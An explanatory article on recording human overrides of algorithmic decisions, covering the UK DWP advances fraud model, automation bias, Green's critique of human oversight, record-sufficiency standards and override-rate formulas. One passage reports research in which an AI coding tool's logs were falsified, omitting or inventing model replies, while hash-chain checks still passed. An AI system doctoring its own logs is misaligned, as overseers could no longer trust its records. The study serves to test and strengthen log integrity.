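# Recording human disagreement with algorithmic recommendations, and how often people override them

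## Shared decisions, overrides and recorded disagreement

In many organisations, an algorithm now scores a benefit claim, a report of child neglect or a defendant awaiting trial, and a member of staff with authority over the outcome accepts or changes its recommendation. A decision made this way is a *co-decision*. Courts, welfare agencies and police forces all make co-decisions, often because lawmakers have allowed algorithms in serious matters only if a person makes the final decision. How much this requirement protects anyone depends on how often staff reject a recommendation, whether they are right to, and whether anybody else can later find out that they did.

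### One request, from flag to appeal

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance of up to its estimated amount. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud among the requests. The steps below come from DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record of December 2025.

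The model uses claim data to calculate the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. If it rates the request as high risk, a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request before DWP pays any money. If the employee declines, the claimant can ask for another advance, and the underlying Universal Credit claim stays open because officials decide eligibility for the benefit separately. The claimant can also appeal through the ordinary process. DWP has no special appeal route for cases the model flagged.

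The employee does not see a risk score or know that the case came from a model. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk. Without them, an employee who received only suspicious cases might start to treat being sent a case as evidence against the claimant.

The model outputs a score without an explicit instruction to refuse, but DWP treats a flag as a prediction of refusal. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment published in July 2025, counts a flag as correct when a human decision-maker then denies payment. By that measure, an officer who pays a flagged request has overridden the model. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that replaces the recommended outcome with another, and the *override rate* is the share of reviewed recommendations that people override. Paying a flagged request is a *correct override* if the claimant was genuine,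 because it replaces a wrong recommendation with a right outcome, and a *mistaken override* if the claimant was a fraudster, because the flag was right.

If a DWP officer wrongly refuses a genuine claimant, the department counts the refusal as a success for the model. Only a later appeal or a second look at the file could show that the officer and the model were both wrong.

### Disagreement that leaves no trace

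*Dissent* is a reviewer's disagreement with a recommendation, whether or not it changes the outcome. It usually accompanies an override, but either can occur without the other.

A person can disagree with an algorithm's recommendation without overriding it. Some agencies require a supervisor to approve any departure from the recommendation. A caseworker there may conclude that the score is wrong and tell the supervisor, who refuses to approve the change. The outcome then matches the recommendation, and anyone who later counts outcomes will count the case as agreement. A caseworker who expects a refusal may say nothing, and then even the supervisor will not know about the disagreement.

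The advances model shows the opposite case. When an officer pays a flagged request, the outcome differs from the one DWP treats the flag as predicting, but the officer never knew of the flag and so was not disagreeing with it. DWP can later match the flag with the payment and count an override. It cannot learn from the officer what was wrong with the model's assessment, because nobody asked. Hiding the score protects the officer's independence but leaves DWP without an explanation. In offices where staff do see the recommendation, an override can also go unexplained if the software stores the new outcome but has no place for the reason.

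Two kinds of record could fill these gaps. A *dissent log* collects reviewers' disagreements, each with the recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reasons. A *co-decision record* covers a single decision, whether the person agreed or disagreed with the system. It includes what the system recommended, what the person saw, what they decided and why. Co-decision records take more work because staff have to explain agreement too, but only they could show whether someone who accepted a recommendation had thought about it.

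Outsiders can see little of what happens to flagged advance requests. In a letter of December 2025, DWP told a parliamentary committee that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests identified by the model over three years, which saved less than £5 million. Those are the cases in which officers' decisions matched the model's flag. Calculating an override rate also requires the number of flagged requests that officers paid, and the department withholds figures on the scale of the model's use. The published figure is consistent with officers overriding half of the flags if the model had flagged 14,000 requests, or nine in ten if it had flagged 70,000.

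The fairness assessment does give relative rates. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flags were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. Officers therefore overrode a larger share of the flags on older claimants. The model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, and officers refused flagged requests from the two groups at about the same rate. DWP took these mismatches as a reason to retrain the model. Counts of who was paid can therefore point to a fault in the tool, but they don't show what officers saw in the files.

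The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, examined whether the model disadvantaged people by nationality, but it relied largely on information from DWP. After discussions and a site visit in which DWP showed it material too sensitive to publish, the IMA accepted in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that the safeguards were effective.

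DWP's use of such tools is still changing. In October 2026 it said that it uses no AI or machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It did not mention the advances model, which triggers a check before payment. A month later, DWP was testing another model to choose existing claims for review, again with staff making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

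### Too much deference and too little

Concern about people who supervise machines is much older than machine learning and began in control rooms and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where automatic systems regulate the work and a human operator stands by. She argued that automating a process can enlarge the problems with the operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge identified two remaining tasks, which were monitoring the system to check that it is working correctly and, when it is not, taking over or calling someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill and an ability to diagnose faults, and an operator who rarely practises either will be worse at both when they are needed.

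Psychologists in aviation gave the name *automation bias* to the tendency to follow automated output while discounting contrary information. It leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka defined for the cockpit in *Automation*, a report to NASA. A commission error happens when someone acts on wrong automated advice without checking it, or despite signs that it is wrong. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it.

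Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave directives that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of these on average.

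Overconfidence in the aid is a poor explanation, since these students put its accuracy at about 82 per cent when it was 94. They also made fewer errors overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 in the unaided group. But the aid added errors that people without it seldom made, and a reviewer is there to catch errors of that kind.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later research and confirmed that imperfect decision aids produce both kinds of error. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence of automation bias outside aviation too, in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

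An officer reviewing advances would make a commission error by refusing a genuine claimant because of the flag. Hiding the score, as DWP does, guards against this. Omission errors arise differently, because an unflagged request may never reach an officer. The department uses the random low-risk cases to find out what the model misses.

People also err in the other direction, rejecting algorithmic advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Someone prone to this tendency, called *algorithm aversion*, will override often and wrongly. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

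*Rubber-stamping* means approving recommendations without examining them. It differs from automation bias, which can lead even a reviewer who has read the whole file to give the machine's answer too much weight. In a list of outcomes, both look the same as careful agreement. If only an override is recorded, it is equally hard to tell whether it came from aversion to the algorithm or from sound judgement.

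### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Legislators have mostly treated these failings as exceptions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made by automated means alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for oversight that is "meaningful". Such *meaningful human involvement* requires a reviewer to have the competence, information and authority to change the outcome, and to use them.

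Green first objects that all three approaches rely on an ability that people often lack. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone approve the output without scrutiny. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good recommendations from bad, and most of the studies he reviews suggest that they cannot: people discount accurate advice, accept inaccurate advice, and override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Meaningful oversight also requires reviewers to understand the tool and weigh all the evidence themselves. But explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

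He also argues, much as Bainbridge did, that agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

Green's second objection is that a human check that reassures the public without catching errors lends legitimacy to an algorithm that might otherwise have met more resistance. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, when passing sentence. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the score's faults, and it upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and its use in those cases can't be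 defended by saying that it made no difference.

Having a human check an algorithm's output also shifts blame onto the person checking. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green argues that the people who chose to deploy the system were more responsible.

The first objection is a strong argument against assuming that reviewers will catch errors, but a weaker one against all human review. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many erroneous scores. He considers it an open empirical question how well human oversight can work at best, and he suggests testing measures such as having reviewers form a preliminary view before they see the algorithm's. The second objection applies however skilled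 the reviewers are. If a tool is unjust even when accurate, as critics say of predictive policing, better reviewers would only make it harder to oppose.

His alternative is *institutional oversight*, which puts the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts a tool. The agency must first explain in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm. He would prohibit some uses outright. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests. He would let a trustworthy algorithm largely take over decisions that need little discretion and bar an untrustworthy one from decisions that need much. In the mixed cases, people should keep deciding alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

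Green would also require the agency to show that the proposed human oversight works. Developers would run laboratory tests of how people use the algorithm, first with lay participants and then with the professionals who will use it. He would treat oversight as ineffective until such tests show otherwise. The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would approve or reject it. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by tracking overrides to check for racial disparities.

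This scheme would have exposed a gap in the evidence on the advances model. DWP reports that officers refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random comparison sample. That is evidence about the model, but it assumes the officers judged correctly, and Green would also ask for evidence about the officers.

Any such evidence has to come from cases in which a person could have disagreed with an algorithm, which raises two questions. Can anyone see afterwards that a reviewer disagreed, and why? And do reviewers disagree when they are free to?

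## What a record of disagreement has to contain

Consider an invented case. A council uses a model to screen claims for help with rent. For a claimant called Ms A, it recommends refusal because of irregular deposits in her bank account. A caseworker reads her statements, sees that the money came from her own savings, and pays the claim. The council's software then stores a single line:

`14 Sep 2026 14:19 | claim 20417 | user 118 | approved`

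Someone who reads this line a year later can't tell whether there was a disagreement. The caseworker may have approved the claim, or approved the recommendation to refuse it. If the model makes the same mistake about other people's savings, nobody looking for earlier examples will find Ms A's case.

The table shows a co-decision record of the same decision. For each field, the last column gives the question that nobody could answer later if the council left that field out.

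| Field | Entry in Ms A's record | Later question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and system version | Claim 20417; screening model 3.2; refusal threshold 0.70 | Which other claims might have the same fault? |
| Recommendation and confidence | Refuse; 0.81 probability of undeclared income | Did the caseworker disagree, and with how confident a system? |
| What the caseworker saw | From 14:02, the claim form and bank statements; from 14:12, the recommendation, the score and the words "irregular deposits" | Could the caseworker have spotted the fault? |
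| Own judgement beforehand | "Eligible, fairly sure", entered at 14:11 | Did the recommendation change the caseworker's mind? |
| Decision | Replaced refusal with payment in full for 26 weeks, 14:19 | What happened to the claim, and was it an override? |
| Reasons | Code: evidence misread. Text: "The three £400 deposits are transfers from her own declared savings (statements, pages 2 and 4). Rule 12 does not count these as income." | What was wrong with the recommendation? |
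| Authority | Caseworker 118; may pay without a team leader's approval | Was the caseworker free to depart from the recommendation? |
| Time spent | 17 minutes, 7 of them after the recommendation appeared | Was there time to examine the file? |
| Later outcome | Added 20 November: quality check confirmed the savings account | Was the override correct or mistaken? |
| Route of challenge | Reconsideration by another officer within one month; model faults to the screening team | Who can reopen the decision, and how? |

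Software could fill in most of the record, since it already holds the version, the score, the screen contents and the times. The caseworker supplies a first judgement, a decision and a reason, and a quality checker adds the outcome two months later.

### Reviewability

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes its model for record-keeping from English administrative law, under which courts check the decisions of public bodies. Judges mainly examine how an official reached a decision, and rarely whether the outcome was right. The official must have considered everything relevant, ignored what was irrelevant and not handed the whole decision to someone else. A decision process that uses an algorithm is *reviewable* if an organisation's records let an outsider later check for the same things.

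Cobbe and colleagues divide the life of a system into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. A dissent log belongs to the decision-making stage and can't replace records from the other three. If Ms A's council had trained its model on files that included no savings accounts, only the model-building records would show this.

They insist on a record of what actually happens at the decision-making stage, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. For example, a manual that tells caseworkers to read bank statements is poor evidence that caseworker 118 read any.

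They also warn against storing everything. The information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate to the scrutiny it supports and clear to the people who will use it. Too much material can make the important parts hard to find, and a log full of claimants' bank details is a privacy risk. Ms A's record therefore refers to two pages of her statements without copying them.

### What each field has to capture

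The record needs more than the model's version number. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an outsider would need in order to check common statements about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. To confirm that the system in use is the one its owner documented, the record has to identify the model and each control around it that can change, such as an approval step. Ms A's record includes the threshold for a similar reason. If the council lowered it from 0.70 to 0.60, the model would still be version 3.2 but would recommend refusing more people.

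What the reviewer saw is the easiest field to lose permanently. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion thread on a European Commission website, Phiri (2026) imagines a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation, and asks whether the organisation could show six months later what was on the screen. Another contributor, Royce Priem, replied that the clinician's view and the chance to intervene exist only at the moment of decision, so they are lost unless the software captures them then. These are practitioners' opinions, but they are hard to dispute for any office that redesigns its screens.

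The field for the displayed recommendation matters even when no recommendation was shown. DWP's officers never see a fraud score for an advance, so their records would read "no recommendation displayed", and a later reader would know not to count a payment as disagreement.

Recording a person's judgement before they see the recommendation allows it to be compared with their final decision. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document assessment tool that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before it shows them the AI's alongside it. Suppose Ms A's caseworker had entered "eligible", seen the recommendation and then refused her. The two entries would suggest that the recommendation changed the caseworker's mind, for better or worse. Without the first entry, the caseworker would appear to have meant to refuse her all along. An office that can't add this step to every claim could use it for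 a random sample.

A yes-or-no field often can't capture the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an air traffic controller who can accept a recommendation, override it, modify it, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, switch off part of the system, or escalate the problem to technical support. A benefits caseworker might likewise reduce a recommended penalty or send the file to a specialist.

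In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for recording such events. Their employer, Brightbeam AI, publishes the format. Software that follows it stores a person's edit to an AI draft as the exact difference between the two versions. It also records a deliberate refusal to decide separately from a timeout. Otherwise, a reviewer who thought a case was beyond their authority would look the same in the record as one who never opened it.

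The authority field records disagreement that a count of outcomes misses. If caseworker 118 had needed a team leader's approval and been refused, the record would need to include both the caseworker's proposed override and the leader's refusal, labelled separately.

Time spent is the weakest evidence in the table, because a file left open for seventeen minutes may have been behind another window. But if the file was open for only four seconds, that is good evidence that nobody read it.

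The outcome field starts empty, and whoever fills it in should add an entry without changing earlier ones. Some cases will never have a recorded outcome. If a claimant accepts a wrongful refusal, for example, the council gets no sign that the refusal was wrong.

### Reason codes and free text

Ms A's record gives the reason twice, as a code and as text. A code takes a second to choose and is easy to count. If caseworkers picked "evidence misread" 300 times in a quarter, the council would know that something needs attention. But a list of codes contains only the reasons its designers foresaw, and the rest end up under "other". An engineer also can't tell from the code what the model misread. The text shows that the model treats transfers between a person's own accounts as income.

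Text takes time to write, which may rule it out in some workplaces. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes that medical AI should learn from clinicians' overrides, argues for responses of one or two clicks. It treats even ten seconds of form-filling as intolerable on a platform that makes dozens of recommendations an hour. At 40 recommendations, that would add up to nearly seven minutes of each hour. The argument for such short responses is weaker in a benefits office, where a caseworker handles fewer decisions and somebody may lose their home because of a wrong one.

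Shahid and colleagues ask for a written rationale as well as tags. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) describes a scheme for assessing research papers that tries to get both from one entry. The reviewer writes a few sentences, and a language model converts them into a score and a reason from a fixed vocabulary. The experiments ran the conversion on existing paper reviews, not with reviewers at work. An office that uses this method should keep the original sentences, since a language model can misread a reason just as the screening model misread a bank statement.

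A workable compromise is for caseworkers to pick a code for every decision and write a sentence explaining each override and a sample of agreements. The sample matters because a caseworker who agrees can pick a code just as quickly without reading the file.

### Reasons written afterwards

Suppose caseworker 118 had written nothing in September and explained the payment only in December, after an auditor asked about it. By then the caseworker would know the payment was under suspicion and could search the file for a justification that had played no part in the decision. Even if the explanation were true, the auditor could not tell it from an excuse.

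*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) recounts that American courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones. The Court reasoned that this keeps agencies accountable and spares the people who sue them from having to respond to changing reasons.

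An office can follow the same distinction by storing a late explanation as a new, dated entry and leaving the original field unchanged, even if blank. Software can also flag delays. One check that Brandes built compares the time of a decision with the time of its record and, by default, flags a gap of more than 24 hours. It can't detect a false time, because it relies on the timestamps in the record.

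### Record sufficiency

Cobbe and her co-authors did not specify a format for individual records. Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, proposes a standard for them. Under this standard, a decision record is *sufficient* if it is true and lets a reader do four things with nothing but the record and its cited material: explain the decision, bound it (know what others may rely on it for), re-derive it, and challenge it. If nobody could re-derive the decision, the record may explain why instead.

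Ten questions follow from these uses. To explain a decision, the reader needs to know what somebody asserted, why the matter was still open, what material the decision-maker considered, who decided, under which rule, and what resulted and for how long. To bound it, the reader also needs to know what the decision does not establish and what must stay true for it to hold. To re-derive it, the reader must know which parts someone else could repeat and which they could not, such as a personal judgement. To challenge it, the reader must know where to object and on what grounds. Brandes justifies each question by showing that at least one of the four uses fails without it.

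Ms A's record answers seven of the ten questions. It leaves out what the payment does not prove, for example that her claims in earlier years were honest. It also leaves out what the payment depends on, perhaps that her savings stay below a legal limit, and whether a second caseworker could reach the same result from the file. The council could add all three in a few lines. None of the ten questions covers what the screen displayed, what the reviewer thought beforehand or how long the review took. Brandes wrote them for decisions of every kind, including those made without an algorithm, so a dissent log needs fields from both lists.

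Brandes also separates four properties that people easily confuse. *Conformance* is what software can check without understanding the case, such as whether the fields are present, filled in and consistent with each other. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. The words "evidence reviewed" in Ms A's reason field would pass the software's checks but be useless to an auditor. *Fidelity* means that the record is true, which someone can establish only by checking other sources, such as the bank's own copy of her statements. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right.

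A record must be adequate and faithful to be sufficient, but the decision it describes can still be bad. Much of the record's value is that it lets a reader who wasn't present find the mistake.

### How little a valid record can contain

Brandes tested how much a format can enforce by writing three fictional records, about a data label, the release of an image, and a change to a clinical trial's registry entry. Brandes then made 164 variants of these records, each with one defect, and checked them against the Disposition Record Kernel, a template from earlier work that specifies which sections a record must have.

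| Defect | Variants | Rejected by the template |
|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is blank | 60 | 0 |
| A field that the subject area requires is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record do not fit together | 30 | 0 |

The template even accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were blank. Three further checks caught the 113 variants the template had missed, but that was certain in advance because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects. For the same reason, the template's result of 51 caught out of 164 doesn't indicate how many faulty records a real office would catch.

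Two other constructed records are more relevant to dissent. In one, Brandes falsified the account of the decision about the data label so that a dissenting vote and a contrary AI output appeared as agreement. This record passed every check, and so would one from which an office had deleted a caseworker's objection. The other record truthfully described a decision in which a system had misapplied its own rule, and it also passed. But a reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would get a different answer, and the record listed where to send an objection.

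Brandes turned to the European Union's Digital Services Act for real records. The Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account, and to file it in a public database. The database format can hold full answers to four of the ten questions and partial answers to two. It has no field for why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could re-derive it, or how to challenge it. However, the Act does require platforms to explain the means of redress in the notice they send the user.

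Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for that. A stricter reading of the grading rule raised the figure to 24. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another said it had copied a date from elsewhere so that the form would upload. A council that made the reason box compulsory could expect some entries like these.

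The evidence is thin. The test records are synthetic, and 23 of the 25 real statements come from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. They also concern content moderation, which may differ a good deal from benefits work. Brandes also did not test whether people who receive a sufficient record are better at explaining or challenging a decision, so the case for the ten questions still rests on argument.

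### Storing each step of an argument

A reviewer may accept most of a system's reasoning but object to one step, which a single reason field records poorly. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a format for industrial data that stores the steps separately. Several AI agents argue for and against each possible label, citing a source for each argument. A *steward*, the employee responsible for the data, can accept, reject, modify or add arguments before the system saves a label.

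Their fullest example is a fictional air-conditioning unit with two possible faults, a drifting sensor and a broken damper linkage. Each argument starts with a score between 0 and 1. Other arguments for the same fault raise it and arguments against lower it, by this rule:

new strength = σ(starting score + 0.3 × total strength of supporters − 0.3 × total strength of attackers)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. One argument for the sensor, from a fault code, starts at 0.70. The two arguments supporting it start at 0.65 and 0.80, and the two attacking it start at 0.75 each. The sum in brackets is therefore 0.70 + 0.435 − 0.45 = 0.685, and applying σ gives 0.665. The software updates all the arguments together and repeats this ten times. The margin for each fault is then the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength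 of those against it.

Before review, the sensor's margin is 0.907 and the linkage's is 0.839. The steward rejects an argument based on a service bulletin because the bulletin covers other serial numbers. The steward also adds an argument based on a technician's note that a new sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's margin drops to −1.016 and the linkage's stays at 0.839, so the system selects the linkage.

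The record of this decision lists three numbered events: the rejection, the addition and the steward's final authorisation. Each entry gives the steward's identity and a reason, and the rejected argument stays on file with its previous strength. In Ms A's case, the caseworker would have rejected the argument based on irregular deposits and added one based on her savings statement. The council could later count how often staff reject the argument about irregular deposits, even when they accept the recommendation.

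Akhtar and Freeman have built only part of this. Their working demonstration labels one temperature sensor in synthetic data, and a second edit to an argument overwrites the first. The record of the air-conditioning fault is only a proposal. The margins are not probabilities. Akhtar and Freeman picked the starting scores by hand, and any argument a steward adds enters at 0.85, which tilts the result towards the steward whether or not the steward is right. The stored events would be useful even without scoring.

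### Objections made before the decision

Ms A's caseworker had the authority to pay her, but many people who disagree with a recommendation can only object and hope that someone else acts on the objection. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would capture such objections before anyone acts. The paper is mainly about the companies that build the most advanced AI, but it recommends the same record for banks, hospitals and ministries. The record would name the people who provided the evidence, anyone who objected in advance and the person who made the decision. It would also state the objections and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, with the outcome added later.

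The full record goes to a *supervisor*, meaning an independent team inside the organisation that can halt certain actions, not a line manager. The public gets a summary that names the person who made the decision and states whether anyone challenged it. Only the supervisor sees challengers' names, so that junior employees can object without being penalised. The public summary does name anyone who overrides a warning.

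In a benefits office, this would protect a caseworker whose team leader blocks an override. It would give less protection to a caseworker who can override alone, as Ms A's caseworker did, because the summary names the decision-maker, who is then also the dissenter. In a small team, colleagues could probably still guess who had objected.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe how the record could look complete but still fail. If someone makes a genuine challenge but logs it after the decision, the record shows that a person objected, but not that the objection could have changed anything. They want organisations to publish how many decisions they recorded, and how many of those were challenged, changed as a result, or stopped. They consider the number changed after a challenge the most informative.

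They support the proposal with theory and precedents from fields such as banking and aviation, but have not tested it. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Keeping a record may also change how staff behave. *Accountability Capture* (2025) found in a survey of practitioners that record-keeping changes behaviour for better and for worse.

### What tamper-proof storage proves

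An office that expects disputes may want a log that nobody can edit unnoticed. The usual method is a *hash chain*, in which software calculates a short fingerprint of each entry and includes it in the next, so altering an old entry breaks every fingerprint after it. If someone outside the council holds a copy of a recent fingerprint, the chain is good evidence that Ms A's record has not changed since the copy was made. Without that copy, the council could rewrite her entry and recalculate the chain.

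The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when it was written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on aider, a program that lets an AI model write code and logs what happens. They added a hash chain to the log and made aider write false logs in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified all 28 logs.

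Careful reading doesn't make up for this. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs from several such programs, then showed each version, altered and original, to three people. Most of the three readers identified the alteration in 37 per cent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected one in 10 per cent of the originals.

Omitted overrides are even harder to detect, because no check that reads only the log can certify that it is complete. Suppose council staff log every override they make in a month. If they had made one more and left it out, the log would be identical. Zhao and colleagues prove a general form of this result, which holds however well the log is signed and sealed.

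A second record that the first writer does not control can expose changes to the first. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages that passed between program and model. In one set of runs, comparing it with the program's own log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The council could make a similar comparison if a different team runs its payment system. Wherever the model recommended refusal and the payment system paid, the dissent log should have an entry, and a missing one would need explaining. The comparison could not recover the caseworker's reason. It would also miss a caseworker who disagreed with the model but said nothing and refused Ms A, because all three logs would match.

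## What an override rate can and cannot show

Suppose the council's dissent log is complete and shows that caseworkers overrode 6.8 per cent of the model's recommendations last year. The council can't tell from this figure whether the review did any good, because that depends on how many recommendations were wrong and whether those were the ones caseworkers overrode.

### Two reviewers with the same rate

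For a yes-or-no decision, three quantities describe the work of a reviewer. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Correct overrides then make up ed of all recommendations and mistaken overrides make up (1 − e)f, so:

override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

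A decision can end up wrong in two ways. The reviewer may let a wrong recommendation stand, or may replace a right one:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without a reviewer, the error rate would be e. Review lowers it by ed − (1 − e)f, so review helps only if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones.

Right recommendations usually far outnumber wrong ones, so most overrides will reject wrong recommendations only if reviewers are much more likely to override a wrong recommendation than a right one. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, reviewers have to be more than nine times as likely to do so. If 1 per cent are wrong, they have to be more than 99 times as likely.

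Take two invented caseworkers, Novak and Reid. Each reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Novak | Reid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 50 | 7 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 18 | 61 |
| Override rate | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Wrong recommendations left standing | 50 | 93 |
| Errors after review | 68 | 154 |

Novak removes almost a third of the 100 errors, while Reid adds 54. Reid would have done about as well by overriding 68 recommendations at random, since about seven of them would have been wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, that if a system is right more than half the time, a reviewer who can't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones should never expect to improve on it.

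They also calculate how much the final number of errors can vary for a given override rate. With 68 overrides, it could be anything from 32, if every override is correct, to 168, if every one is mistaken. Conversely, very different behaviour can produce the same final accuracy. Suppose a system is right in 70 per cent of cases. A reviewer who overrides all its wrong recommendations and four in seven of its right ones ends up with 60 per cent accuracy. So does a reviewer who overrides only one recommendation in ten and is mistaken every time.

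These formulas treat all errors as equally bad. If leaving an error in place does k times as much harm as a mistaken override, review helps when k × ed exceeds (1 − e)f. Reid's review would help only if k were above 8.7.

### The most a reviewer can have caught

Because mistaken overrides can't be fewer than zero, ed can't be larger than the override rate. Dividing by e gives an upper limit on the share of errors caught:

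d ≤ override rate ÷ e

If reviewers override 0.5 per cent of recommendations and 10 per cent are wrong, they can have caught at most 5 per cent of the errors, even if every override was correct. If only 0.5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the same override rate could mean that reviewers caught every error or that they caught none. The maximum share of errors that could have been caught is 68 per cent for both Novak and Reid, although Novak caught 50 per cent and Reid caught 7 per cent.

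A high override rate can also show that reviewers are rejecting correct recommendations. If they override 30 per cent of recommendations and only 10 per cent are wrong, then they are overriding correct recommendations in at least 20 per cent of all cases.

Both calculations need a value for e, which has to come from the cases under review because a developer may have tested on easier ones. An organisation could have someone decide a random sample of those cases afresh, which will give a range for e. If e is between 5 and 15 per cent, an override rate of 0.5 per cent puts the limit on d between 3.3 and 10 per cent.

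*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on testing AI-written software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its recommendations. That inference is fair over thousands of decisions but not over a hundred. If 0.5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a batch of 100 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no errors, and a perfect reviewer would then override nothing.

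### Skill and readiness to override

Reviewers differ in how well they distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, and also in how much evidence they want before they override. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures the two separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for a person correcting AI-assisted work. In the notation used here, they are:

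sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(d) − Φ⁻¹(f)

criterion = −½ [Φ⁻¹(d) + Φ⁻¹(f)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 2 per cent becomes −2.05. Novak, with d at 50 per cent and f at 2 per cent, has a sensitivity of 2.05. Reid's sensitivity is 0.02, which means almost no ability to tell the cases apart. The criterion is 1.03 for Novak and 1.48 for Reid, and a higher value means more reluctance to override.

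A manager who thought Reid too timid might ask for twice as many overrides. If Reid's sensitivity did not improve, Reid would then correct about 14 errors and create about 122, leaving 208 errors in total.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also deals with small numbers. A reviewer who catches three errors out of three has d = 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the number caught and one to the number of errors, which gives 3.5 ÷ 4, or 87.5 per cent.

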